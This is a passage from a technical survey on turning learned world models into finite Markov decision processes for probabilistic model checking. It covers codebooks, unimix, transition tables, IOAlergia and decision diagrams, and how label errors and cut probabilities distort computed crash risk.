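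Five of the eight codes were in use. The code gave 0.036 bits of information about the activity for both the grip and shape pairs, and 0.117 bits for the timing pair. Telling two equally common activities apart takes 1 bit. All five activities had the same most common code, so a majority vote would not separate any of the pairs. That code covered nearly all of archery, about 90% of bowling and about 70% of marching.

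Liu reports significant differences ($p < 0.001$ in all three comparisons), but the tests treat the 1,568 patches of each video as independent. Liu acknowledges that the effective sample is closer to nine or ten videos per activity, and at that size a 10% share is about one video. The activities also have different backgrounds. Liu interprets the shared code as a sign that the model has learned physics common to all the activities, but also attributes it partly to having only eight codes. Under either explanation, this codebook is too coarse for safety labels.

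### Codes that are stored image patches

Dedieu and colleagues built a tokenizer in which every code does have a visible meaning. A Craftax-classic image is 63 × 63 pixels and consists of a 9 × 9 grid of tiles, each 7 × 7 pixels. Their nearest-neighbour tokenizer cuts the image along this grid and handles each patch $p$ separately. The codebook starts empty and stores actual patches $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The code for $p$ is

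$$q = \begin{cases} \arg\min_i \lVert p - e_i \rVert^2 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert p - e_i \rVert^2 \le \tau, \\ K+1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the second case, the program adds $p$ to the codebook as entry $K+1$. Decoding looks up the stored patch, so neither encoding nor decoding needs a neural network.

Dedieu and colleagues set $\tau = 0.75$ and allowed 4,096 codes. With colour values between 0 and 1, changing a single pixel by 0.5 in all three colours gives a squared distance of $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, which equals the threshold. A larger change in that pixel creates a new code unless another stored patch is close. A smaller change keeps the same code, so a hazard that shows only as a faint mark would get the same code as an ordinary patch.

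Once the nearest-neighbour tokenizer stores an entry, that entry never changes. In a VQ-VAE, the codebook vectors keep moving during training, so code 17 may stand for something different a thousand updates later, and the transformer has to learn from codes whose meanings change. Replacing a patch-wise VQ-VAE with the nearest-neighbour tokenizer raised the agent's reward from 58.92% to 64.96% of the maximum. The new tokenizer also had eight times as many codes, which Dedieu and colleagues found critical, so the gain may not come from the fixed codebook alone. Changing how the transformer was trained raised the reward further to 67.42%, above the 65.0% of human experts.

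A person can look at each stored patch once and write down what it shows. There are at most 4,096 patches to inspect, compared with $4096^{81} = 2^{972}$ possible frames. A label such as "monster next to the player" is then a condition on which patches appear at a few grid positions. It also applies to frames that are not in the recordings, as long as they consist of known patches.

The method suits this game unusually well. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which don't line up with the tiles, the reward fell to 45.55%. Even in Craftax-classic, lighting and random texture give the same object several codes, and camera images could produce far too many codes to inspect. Labels also can't refer to anything outside the player's view, because the patches don't include it.

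### How label errors enter the computed risk

Suppose a labelling method marks 2% of the unsafe codes as safe. The resulting error in the crash probability depends on how often runs enter those codes. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe codes and $M$ the mislabelled ones among them. Under a policy $\pi$, let $w_\pi(u)$ be the probability that $u$ is the first unsafe code a run enters. If a run ends when it crashes, then

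$$\text{true risk} = \sum_{u \in U} w_\pi(u), \qquad \text{computed risk} = \sum_{u \in U} w_\pi(u) - \sum_{u \in M} w_\pi(u).$$

The number of codes in $M$ doesn't appear in the error. If runs continue after a crash, some will later enter a correctly labelled unsafe code, which makes the error smaller.

Take 1,000 unsafe codes, 20 of them mislabelled, and a true risk of 0.05:

| Share of crashes that enter a mislabelled code | Computed risk |
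|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04995 |
| 2% | 0.049 |
| 60% | 0.02 |

In the last case, the system passes the check against a limit of 0.03 that it actually violates. A single mislabelled code that received 60% of the crashes would cause the same error, while 500 mislabelled codes that no run enters would cause none. The effect of labelling a safe code as a crash also depends on how often runs visit it. If the code for "clear" is mislabelled this way, the robot's computed risk is 1 from the start.

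Mootz and colleagues trained a classifier on the planner's latent and set its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards as safe. On test data it accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, because the latent held almost no information about the block. With the separate safety encoder, the rates were 2.1% for all hazards and 2.9% for those caused by the block. The 2% target applies only to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. If a policy often steered towards the block, the classifier on the planner's latent would miss closer to 15% of hazards.

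The problem is worse when the checker also chooses the policy. Suppose from some state, action A leads to crash code $u$ with probability 0.5, action B leads to crash code $v$ with probability 0.01, and all other outcomes are safe. The true maximum risk is 0.5 and the true minimum is 0.01. If $u$ is labelled safe, the checker reports a maximum of 0.01 and a minimum of 0, and it wrongly chooses A as the safest action.

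Label audits should therefore focus on the codes that policies visit, including the policies that the checker returns. In this example, the policy reported as safest takes A and reaches $u$ in half of its runs. A person who then inspects the decoded image or the true situation can correct the label and run the check again. Following the policy reported as worst would not uncover the mistake, because that policy takes B.

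## Building the transition table

With its states labeled, the finite MDP still needs transition probabilities $P$. A trained world model represents them implicitly, in a network that computes the next-state distribution for one state and action at a time. If the full state is discrete and has few possible values, a program can run the network on every state-action pair and store the results in a table.

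### Listing every state

Take a world model without memory whose code has $n$ latent factors with $m$ classes each. The program then works as follows:

1. Number the codes. Reading a code as an $n$-digit number in base $m$ gives it an index between 0 and $m^n - 1$. A discrete memory simply adds more digits.
2. For each index and each action, rebuild the input format that the network was trained on, often one-hot vectors, and run the network. The program knows the whole list in advance, so it can process thousands of pairs in one batch.
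3. Turn the output into a row of the table. A network that predicts the factors independently returns $n \times m$ class probabilities, and the probability of a next code $(c_1, \dots, c_n)$ is the product $p_1(c_1)\, p_2(c_2) \cdots p_n(c_n)$. Rescale the row so that it sums to 1 despite rounding errors.
4. Add termination through the extra state "ended". Multiply the row for state $s$ by the predicted probability that the episode continues, and send the rest to "ended", which loops to itself.
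5. Store the predicted reward for each state and action. The Storm tutorial defines rewards as non-negative, so penalties need a separate list of positive costs.
6. Attach the labels and the initial state.

Step 4 applies termination when a run leaves $s$, not when it arrives. Otherwise a run that ends in a crash would go straight to "ended" without passing through a state labelled "crash", and the checker would miss the crash.

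Rewards are not needed to compute the crash probability, but they allow other queries on the same table, such as the expected damage before the episode ends.

### Handing the table to a checker

Storm and PRISM both accept finished tables. *Building DTMCs*, in the documentation for Storm's Python interface, Stormpy, shows how to fill a sparse matrix row by row or convert a NumPy array into one. PRISM reads text files with one transition per line, in the format described in its *Explicit Model Files*.

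Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, introduced a binary format that both checkers can read, starting with PRISM 4.10 and Storm 1.12. It stores an MDP in a few arrays. For the robot at the ledge, with "clear", "near edge", "goal" and "crash" numbered 0 to 3, they are:

| Array | Content |
|---|---|
| state to choices | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| choice to branches | 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
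| branch to target | 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 2, 3 |
| branch to probability | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |

The state "near edge" is state 1. In the first array, the entries for states 1 and 2 are 1 and 3, so state 1 has choices 1 and 2, which are "go" and "back". In the same way, the second array gives choice 1 the branches 2 and 3, which lead to the crash (state 3) and the goal (state 2) with probability 0.5 each. Other arrays hold labels, rewards and the values of the latent factors in each state, so a person can trace a suspicious state back to its code.

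On 36 benchmark models, Storm loaded these files much faster than it built the same models from high-level descriptions or read them from its older text format. Andriushchenko and colleagues advise against the common workaround of writing the list of states as a PRISM program, because the files become huge and slow to parse.

### Exploring from the start or fixing a policy

The program can also start at $s_0$ and query the network only for states it has already found, as the Storm tutorial does for its board game. This saves work if most transitions have probability zero, for example when each action leads to one or two next codes. The tutorial's library stops at a user-set maximum number of states, so the exploration can't run forever.

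Fixing the agent's policy can reduce the table further. The result is a Markov chain, a model without choices, whose transition probabilities are averages over the policy's actions:

$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s, a, s') .$$

Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built such chains for trained game-playing agents, using handwritten environment models instead of learned ones. Their agents sample actions from a distribution, so the program follows every action that has positive probability. They compared this with following only the most likely action. The last column in the table below gives a bound that covers all policies.

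| Property | Most likely action only | Every action the agent may take | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Crazy Climber: eventually collide | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

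In Crazy Climber, the shortcut changed the collision probability from 1 to 0. A likely reason is that the real agent takes bad actions with a small probability, and without a time limit it eventually takes one at the wrong moment.

Querying the agent's network takes most of the time. Building and checking the chain for Crazy Climber took 1,313 seconds, or about 32 milliseconds per state, and model checking was a negligible part of that. The complete MDP, which required no queries to the network, took 0.4 seconds.

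The policy must also return the same action each time the program queries it with a given state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) fixed the random seeds so that language models choosing actions would meet this requirement. As with the game-playing agents, the method requires a policy without memory.

The same construction works for a policy that the checker itself computed. In the board game, Volk and colleagues took the policy with the best chance of winning and computed its probability of collecting all the cherries, which was 0.77. A policy aimed at cherries reaches 0.91. For a world model, one could compute the policy that is best at reaching the goal and then check how often it crashes.

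### When every code can follow every other

For a typical world model, exploring from the start saves nothing, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. DreamerV3 also sets a minimum probability through unimix, which mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution. Hafner and colleagues introduced it to prevent spikes in the KL loss during training. With 32 classes per factor, each class has a probability of at least $0.01/32 \approx 0.0003$. With 32 such factors, each joint code has a probability of at least

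$$\left(\frac{0.01}{32}\right)^{32} \approx 7 \times 10^{-113}$$

at every step, whatever the current state and action.

This makes "eventually crash" meaningless unless episodes can end safely. Let $\delta$ be the smallest probability, over all states and actions, of moving to an unsafe code. If at least one code is unsafe, $\delta$ is positive, and

$$\Pr(\text{no unsafe code in } T \text{ steps}) \le (1 - \delta)^T \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty .$$

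The bound holds for every policy, so the maximum and minimum crash probabilities are both 1. A checker that first analyses which states can reach which others would report this immediately. Plain value iteration could stop too early and report almost 0. We can't infer anything about the environment from either number.

How soon the artificial crashes appear depends on how "crash" is labeled. If the label requires one particular combination of classes across all 32 factors, a crash could take around $10^{112}$ steps to appear. If it requires only a single class of a single factor, uniform draws alone produce a crash about once every 3,200 steps.

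Making the goal absorbing, so that a run that reaches it stays there, avoids the trivial answer but does not remove the distortion. For example, if the robot's four situations are the four classes of one latent factor, unimix multiplies each of the robot's transition probabilities by 0.99 and adds 0.0025.

| Robot's MDP | Minimum crash probability from "clear" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0.05 |
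| with unimix, goal and crash absorbing | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| with unimix in every state | 1 | 1 |

With unimix, the robot violates the requirement of at most 0.05 even when the goal is absorbing. Its safest policy can now crash, because backing away from the edge leads to a crash with probability 0.0025.

In a full-sized code, unimix affects a large share of all steps. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to using the network's distribution with probability 0.99 and otherwise picking a class uniformly. With 32 factors, the chance that at least one class comes from the uniform part is

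$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275 .$$

The uniform draw sometimes picks the expected class. Allowing for this, the sampled code differs from the expected one in about 27% of steps, even when the network puts practically all its probability on one code. DreamerV3's agent learns well from such rollouts, so one unexpected factor probably does little harm to its training. A model checker, however, counts every path, including those on which the unexpected factor indicates a crash.

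Reading the class probabilities before the program mixes in the uniform part (unimix) keeps that part out of the table, but the table then describes a slightly different model from the one the agent trained in. DreamerV3 also applies unimix to its encoder, so the codes of real observations contain the same noise unless the program always takes the encoder's most probable class. Even without unimix, the softmax gives every class at least a small positive probability.

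Ordinary 32-bit floating point can hide this because the smallest positive number it can store is about $10^{-45}$, so a program would round $7 \times 10^{-113}$ to zero. 64-bit floating point can represent that number. The same network could therefore give a crash probability of 1 in one format and less than 1 in the other.

Full rows also take more memory. With four actions, 64 gigabytes hold only about 32,000 states if every state can lead to every other, compared with 400 million if each state has ten transitions.

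### How successors multiply

Ignoring tiny probabilities shortens the rows, but they can still be very long. If a network predicts its factors independently, each uncertain factor multiplies the number of likely next codes. Five uncertain binary factors give $2^5 = 32$ likely next codes, and 32 such factors give $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. At 16 bytes per transition, a single row of that length takes about 69 gigabytes.

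Many of these codes may be impossible. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left or the right with equal probability, and the code has one bit for "robot on the left" and another for "robot on the right", so exactly one bit should be 1. A predictor that treats the bits as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so half the probability goes to codes with two robots or none. Hafner and colleagues use such a factorized predictor because it makes sampling fast, and their loss encourages codes it can predict well. A few remaining impossible combinations may not affect an agent's score, but in the table each becomes a state with its own transitions and labels.

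IRIS can avoid this problem because it predicts each token from the tokens already drawn for the same frame. Building a row then requires a search through partial frames, and the network must run again for each partial frame that the search extends.

### Cutting small probabilities and reporting an interval

To keep the rows short, the program can store only the most probable successors:

1. Sort the next codes by probability and keep the largest until the rest add up to at most a chosen loss, such as 0.001.
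2. Send the lost probability to an extra state, the sink, which loops to itself.
3. Compute the crash probability twice, first counting the sink as safe and then as a crash.

The model's true crash probability lies between the two results, because the chance of a crash after any cut transition is between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to the two runs for codes with unknown labels.

*STAMINA* (2019) describes a tool that applies this idea to continuous-time models with infinitely many states and no actions. It replaces states that have a low estimated probability with one absorbing state and checks the resulting model with PRISM. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, which differ by the probability of ending in the absorbing state. The tool can then lower its threshold, add more states and check again. *Approximation Techniques for Stochastic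 Analysis of Biological Systems* (2019) explains why the true probability lies between the bounds. The lower bound omits runs that would have returned from the removed states and reached the target, while the upper bound counts every run that enters those states as reaching it.

With a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the interval for a property with a limit of $T$ steps is no wider than

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T .$$

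For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the interval is at most 0.095 wide. If the lower bound is 0.02, the crash probability could be as high as 0.115, so the interval is too wide to decide whether the system meets a limit of 0.05. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 narrows the interval to at most 0.01. Without a step limit or a safe way for runs to end, the loss accumulates until the upper bound is 1.

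Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, instead of using a sink, can remove the events that the check is meant to detect. Suppose a state leads to a crash with probability 0.0005 per step and otherwise loops to itself. If the program drops every transition below 0.001 and rescales, the crash probability becomes 0. The correct value over 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.39$. With a sink, the result would be the interval from 0 to 0.39, which is wide enough to show that the threshold was too high.

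Unimix makes cutting small probabilities almost useless for large codes. If a code has 32 factors of 32 classes and the network puts practically all its probability on one next code, unimix lowers that code's probability to 0.73. The 992 codes that differ from it in one factor have a combined probability of 0.23, and the roughly 477,000 that differ in two have 0.035. Reducing the lost probability to 0.001 requires keeping about 115 million successors for one state and one action. Even a code with 8 factors of 8 classes would need about 780 successors per row, or 13 billion transitions per action for its 17 million states. Without unimix, a single successor would be enough in both cases. Anyone who wants to cut small probabilities should therefore remove the uniform part first.

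### The Gumbel state space model

In *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, presented as work in progress at a workshop in May 2026, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues designed a world model whose states a program can list. Their Gumbel state space model (GSSM) adapts Dreamer by making the latent code much smaller and replacing the GRU's vector of real numbers with a discrete memory.

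The encoder turns an observation into a code $o$ made up of a few categorical variables. A second network uses $o$, the memory $h$ and the action to predict distributions for the next code and the next memory. Both networks use Gumbel-softmax in training. A decoder reconstructs observations, and two small networks are meant to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training largely follows DreamerV3.

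If $O$ is the set of codes and $H$ the set of memory values, the full state is a pair $(o, h)$ from $O \times H$. A program runs the predictor for every pair and action, and adds the predicted rewards and endings. Hudák and colleagues treat the result as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees $o$ but not $h$.

An ordinary MDP check lets the policy use the whole state, including the part hidden from the agent. Its maximum crash probability is still a valid upper limit, since hiding information can't give the agent new ways to crash. But its minimum may be lower than any real agent can achieve. Exact verification of POMDPs is undecidable in general, so Storm computes lower and upper bounds. Volk and colleagues show the difference in a version of their board game where someone randomly steals fruit before the start. The best chance of winning is 0.666 if the player knows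 what is left on the trees and 0.660 otherwise.

The experiments so far cover only fully observable environments, so they don't show whether the discrete memory can replace a GRU in tasks that need memory. The first experiments used images of handwritten digits. In one task, the model had to learn arithmetic from three actions: add one to the digit, subtract one, or leave it unchanged. The environment sometimes applied the wrong action, for example subtracting instead of adding in 10% of cases. Training did not use the digits' labels. For these tests, Hudák and colleagues left out the memory and the predictors for reward and episode ending, and allowed 256 codes. The complete table has $256 \times 3 = 768$ rows and at most 196,608 probabilities, which any checker can handle.

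The model learned the task, but it used 256 states when ten would have been enough, one for each digit. Only about ten of the 256 codes decoded to clear images. The rest decoded to blurred digits or mixtures, such as shapes between a 3 and an 8. Using fewer codes made the model learn the digits less well, and using more increased the share of codes with no clear meaning.

Runs that started from real images mostly stayed among the clear codes. But Hudák and colleagues warn that even a small probability of reaching the unclear ones could be fatal for model checking, since nobody knows what those states represent. They suggest removing unlikely states after training. A program that does this should redirect the probability of reaching the removed states to a sink, for the reasons given above.

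Bisimulation minimisation, a standard way to shrink a finite model, merges states that have the same labels and equivalent transition probabilities. It reduced the board game model in the Storm tutorial by 95% without affecting its behaviour. A learned table will probably shrink much less, because the network gives slightly different probabilities even for two codes that have the same meaning. Merging approximately equal states would reduce the table further, but the results would no longer be exact for the learned model.

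In a second set of experiments, Hudák and colleagues repeated a loop of learning and checking:

1. Collect data, at first with random actions.
2. Train the GSSM on the data and extract the finite MDP.
3. Have Storm compute the best policy for this MDP.
4. Run that policy in the real environment, using the encoder to turn each observation into a code, and continue with the new data.

The paper tests its method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on simulators of models written in the PRISM language. Storm's policies were competitive with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although the paper gives no scores. A policy can be good even if the table is inaccurate, as long as the table ranks the actions correctly in the states that matter, but a crash probability depends on the numbers themselves.

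The loop was also unstable. Storm's policies always take the same action in a given state, so the new data covered little of the environment. Adding a few random actions helped somewhat. Observations in these environments consist of only a few numbers, so training favoured a predictable code over accurate reconstruction, and the code often collapsed to a handful of states. In the PRISM environments, a code that separated few situations at the start of training did not become more detailed later. The networks also predicted rewards and endings poorly when these occur in only a few states. In a table, such an error could leave out an ending or spread it over neighbouring states.

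The most serious problem for model checking is in the predictor. When Hudák and colleagues ran the model on its own predicted codes, the imagined sequences drifted away from the correct ones, apparently because the predictor and the encoder used the codes differently. Decoding each predicted code into an observation and encoding it again before the next step corrected the sequences. The extracted table contains the predictor's transitions without this correction, so a model checker would analyze the version that diverges.

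For such a small code, the correction could become part of the table. Decode each of the 256 codes, encode the result, and let $R(o, o')$ be the probability that code $o$ comes back as $o'$. The corrected transitions for a model without memory are

$$P'(s, a, o') = \sum_{o} P(s, a, o)\, R(o, o') ,$$

which is a single matrix multiplication per action. Hudák and colleagues don't try this, and prefer to change the training so that encoder and predictor agree. The corrected table would reproduce the procedure that worked in their tests, but it would also inherit any errors in the decoder.

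### Learning an automaton from code traces

As an alternative, Hudák and colleagues propose dropping the predictor. They would train the encoder and decoder as an autoencoder and use a separate algorithm, IOAlergia, to learn the transitions from recorded sequences of codes and actions. They have not yet tested this. Mao, Chen and colleagues developed IOAlergia in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) for systems whose inner workings are unknown.

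IOAlergia starts by arranging the recordings in a tree. Sequences share a path for as long as their codes and actions agree, and each branch stores the number of recordings that followed it. Dividing these counts by their totals would already give an MDP, but one in which every history is a separate state. The algorithm therefore merges nodes that have the same label, here the same code, and whose futures don't differ significantly. Suppose that the recordings contain a certain action $n_1$ times at one node and $n_2$ times at another, and that a certain outcome followed in a share $r_1$ of the first cases and $r_2$ of the second. The two nodes pass the test if

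$$|r_1 - r_2| < \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln(2/\varepsilon)} \; \big( n_1^{-1/2} + n_2^{-1/2} \big) ,$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ leads to more merging. They must pass for every action and outcome, and so must all pairs of corresponding nodes further down the tree. Nodes that match no existing state become new states. At the end, the counts of the merged nodes give the transition probabilities.

This procedure can undo some of the damage done by an encoder that merges states. Recall the robot whose encoder gives "clear" and "near edge" the same code M. In 1,000 runs that always go on, the first "go" from M never led to a crash, but a second "go" from M did so in 50 of 100 cases. The difference is 0.5. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is

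$$\left( \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1000}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}} \right) \times 1.36 \approx 0.18 ,$$

so IOAlergia keeps two states with code M, one for each situation. The crash probability is then correct from both, at 0.05 and 0.5. The learned MDP has no action "back", however, because no recorded run used it.

With fewer than about 128 runs in the same proportions, the limit would exceed 0.5 and the algorithm would merge the two states. It merges states unless the data provide evidence that they differ, and the test for an action always passes if one of the nodes has no data for that action. Rarely visited dangerous states are therefore the most likely to be merged into safe ones.

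Mao and colleagues tested IOAlergia on a simulated slot machine in which the player chooses which of three reels to spin. For the largest version, which allows ten spins, IOAlergia reduced a tree with 482,943 nodes to exactly the 1,727 states of the true model. As the data grows without limit, the learned maximum and minimum probabilities of properties such as "eventually crash" converge to the true ones. This guarantee holds for formulas of linear temporal logic, which describe single runs, but not for all of PCTL.

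The guarantee also requires that, in the true system, the current state, the action and the next code together determine the next state. A second slot machine violated this condition because two kinds of "bar" symbol looked the same but led to different odds. As with the robot's merged states, a good result at the start of a run hid a large error in the middle. The learned models still approximated the overall probabilities of the prizes well, but when the first two reels showed bars, the learned probability of a third bar was between 0.03 and 0.07, while the true value was 0.30.

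An encoder can easily give the same code to two states that the same action can lead to. If "go" from "clear" could leave the robot either in "clear" or near the edge, both with code M, no amount of data would let IOAlergia identify the state from the sequence of codes. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) notes that IOAlergia then learns a deterministic approximation, which often has more states than the true model. Users also can't choose the number of states directly.

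In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) ran the test whose data most resemble a world model's. They grouped continuous observations from four control tasks into clusters, which serve as codes, and ran IOAlergia on the resulting sequences. They began with 2,500 recorded episodes per task from trained agents. PRISM then computed the policy most likely to reach the goal, and each of 15 to 25 further rounds added 50 episodes played with the current policy.

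| Task | Clusters | States in the final MDP | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 128 | 213 | 88% |
| Lunar Lander, hand-chosen features | 512 | 1,122 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander, automatic features | 512 | 1,100 | 35% |

The final models have more states than clusters because IOAlergia splits a cluster when what happens next depends on what came before it. Without clustering, the same recordings would have given between 210,000 and 560,000 states, since no continuous observation occurred twice. A world model with $10^{48}$ codes would have a similar problem, because IOAlergia can only merge nodes with identical codes. As in the GSSM experiments, the success rates measure how good the policies are, not whether PRISM's probabilities were accurate.

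IOAlergia and the network also make opposite errors on events missing from the recordings. The network's softmax gives every next code some probability, even if the transition is impossible. IOAlergia gives probability zero to any unrecorded transition, so if no recorded run crashes, the learned MDP has a crash probability of exactly 0. It can miss ordinary events too. In a small grid world, the Baum-Welch comparison found observations that the MDP learned by IOAlergia could not produce. When running a policy, Tappler and colleagues' agent keeps track of up to four states it might be in, because the cluster it observes may not be among the successors in the learned MDP.

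A user can reduce these risks with knowledge from outside the recordings. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a software library that lets users change the merge test. In its car alarm example, lock and door actions determine the alarm's physical state, and the modified test uses this to ensure that each learned state corresponds to only one physical state. For a world model trained in a simulator, a similar rule could forbid merging a node known to be near a crash with one known to be safe, even with too few recordings for the statistical test to distinguish them.

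## Encoding the transitions as logic or decision diagrams

A transition table has a row for every state and action, so it would be too large to build for a 64-bit code. Symbolic encodings instead describe the transitions with formulas or diagrams over the bits or factors, so that one operation covers many states. This works only if the transitions have a regular structure, which ordinary training does nothing to encourage in a neural network.

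### Decision diagrams

Suppose a robot's code has three bits: near the edge, moving fast, and lamp on. The table gives the exact probability that the action "go" leads directly to a crash, followed by the probability a trained network might output.

| Near edge | Fast | Lamp | Exact | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 |
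| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1012 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0987 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9021 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8996 |

To turn a column into a decision diagram, start with a tree that tests the three bits in turn. It has seven tests and eight leaves. Then apply two rules until neither changes anything:

1. Merge parts of the tree that are identical.
2. Delete any test whose two branches lead to the same place.

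In the exact column, the lamp never matters, and speed matters only near the edge. The diagram therefore needs only two tests and three leaves: 0 away from the edge, 0.1 near the edge if slow, and 0.9 near the edge if fast. A diagram whose leaves can hold any number is a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD). If the only leaves are 0 and 1, it is a binary decision diagram (BDD), which represents a set of states. The BDD for the states in which "go" can cause an immediate crash needs only one test, "near edge".

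For a whole transition matrix, the diagram tests two copies of every bit, the current one and the next one, and the order of the tests can greatly affect its size. For an action that leaves all three bits unchanged, the diagram has to compare each new bit with its old value. If it tests each new bit right after the old one, it contains three tests per bit, or nine in total. If it tests all the old bits first, it needs a separate branch for each of their eight combinations, and the total is 21. For $n$ bits, the totals are $3n$ and $3(2^n - 1)$. With 64 bits, the first order gives 192 tests and the second about $5.5 \times 10^{19}$.

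### How PRISM and Storm compute with diagrams

Users of PRISM describe a system as a set of modules with a few variables each. PRISM builds a small diagram for each module and combines them, so it never lists the states. It explores from $s_0$ as an explicit checker does, but finds the successors of a whole set of states in one BDD operation. *Implementation of Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Systems* (Parker, 2002) covers the techniques needed to make this efficient for probabilistic models.

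Probabilities are harder to handle than sets. Value iteration assigns a number to every state, and after a few rounds these numbers are often nearly all different. Their diagram then has almost as many leaves as there are states, and calculating with it can be much slower than with a sparse matrix. Hybrid engines therefore keep the matrix as a diagram but store the values in an ordinary array. At eight bytes per value, 64 gigabytes hold the values of 8 billion states, which is 20 times the 400 million in the earlier estimate for explicit tables but far fewer than the number of codes in DreamerV2.

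*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) recommends sparse matrices for small and moderately sized models and MTBDDs for gigantic ones. *A storm is Coming* compares the engines and finds no clear winner. Storm's hybrid engine usually beats the diagram-only engine, but it runs out of resources on several large examples that the diagram-only engine can handle. The symbolic engines also support fewer kinds of query. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, only the sparse engine can handle several objectives at once or reachability within a cost limit. Storm can also build a model as a diagram, merge equivalent states, and convert only the smaller result to a sparse matrix.

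### Do learned latents have the right structure?

Independent categorical factors seem to allow a compact encoding, because a distribution over 32 factors with 32 classes each takes only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ numbers, although it covers $32^{32}$ codes.

The factors have to stay in separate diagrams, because multiplying them into one MTBDD loses this advantage. Take three independent bits that are 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their eight combinations have eight different probabilities, from 0.504 down to 0.006, so the joint diagram needs seven tests and eight leaves to represent what three numbers could specify. For 32 such bits, the joint diagram can have $2^{32}$ leaves.

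The bigger problem is that these 1,024 numbers describe the successors of one state only. For the next state, the network computes 1,024 new ones, because each factor's distribution depends on the whole current code. The encoding would be compact if each new factor depended on only a few current ones, called its parents. Here is the size of the tables for one action, at eight bytes per number:

| Parents per factor | Rows per factor | Memory for all 32 factors |
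|---|---|---|
| 3 | $32^3 = 32{,}768$ | 0.27 gigabytes |
| 4 | about 1 million | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 5 | about 34 million | 275 gigabytes |
| 32 | $32^{32} \approx 10^{48}$ | no saving over listing every code |

The predictors in Dreamer and DWMR are ordinary networks in which every output can depend on every input factor. One could change one factor at a time and, for each output, drop the factors that hardly affect it. But a test on sampled codes can't prove that a factor never matters, and a safety property may depend on a factor that matters only in rare situations.

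Even if each factor has few parents, the function that the model checker has to compute may not be compact. Suppose that the label "crash" depends on one factor and that each factor has three parents. The probability of a crash within one step then depends on up to 3 factors, within two steps on up to 9, within three on up to 27, and within four possibly on all 32. The transitions may fit into a quarter of a gigabyte while the function is too large to store. Hand-written models can have this problem too, but they often have parts that barely interact.

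### Nearly equal probabilities

Another obstacle is that a decision diagram merges only values that are exactly equal. The eight values in the learned column of the robot's table all differ, so the diagram keeps all seven tests, even though the network has learned, to within a few thousandths, that the lamp is irrelevant.

Rounding to two decimals restores the small diagram. It also turns the first four probabilities into 0, which can erase rare crashes in the same way as dropping small probabilities and rescaling the rest. Rounding errors also add up over time, like the probability lost to cut transitions. Shifting 0.0001 of probability in each of 32 factors can shift up to 0.0032 in the joint distribution at every step. Over 100 steps, the error could reach $1 - 0.9968^{100} \approx 0.27$. The actual error may be much smaller, but this bound is too loose for checking a limit of 0.05. Storing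 lower and upper bounds for each merged group would give a valid interval instead of a single wrong number, although the interval would widen in much the same way.

Rounding reduces the number of leaves but not necessarily the number of tests. The diagram of an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 64 bits has only two leaves, but it typically needs on the order of $2^{64}/64 \approx 3 \times 10^{17}$ tests. A diagram with few leaves is small only if the function also has a regular pattern.

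Choosing a good order is difficult for learned codes as well. PRISM orders variables as the user declares them, and users usually declare related variables together, but the bits of a learned code come in no particular order. Suppose an encoder stores everything twice, so that bits 33 to 64 repeat bits 1 to 32. The BDD for the set of valid codes has 96 tests if each bit is next to its copy, and about 13 billion if the bits keep their original order. Correlations between bits would reveal this duplication, but less obvious dependencies are harder to find, and computing the best order is intractable in general.

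### Tokens as a sequence of small steps

A symbolic model can copy the way IRIS generates a frame, one token after another. It splits each time step into 16 small steps, and every small step adds one token with 512 possible values:

1. In a state with a complete frame, the agent chooses an action.
2. In each of the next 16 small steps, the model draws one token. The agent has no choice here, since otherwise it could react to a half-finished frame.
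3. After the last token, the oldest frame leaves the window and a new time step begins.

Labels such as "crash" apply only to complete frames, and a limit of $T$ time steps becomes a limit of $17T$ transitions if choosing the action counts as a transition. The same method works for independent factors, as long as the state keeps the old code until all the new factors are drawn.

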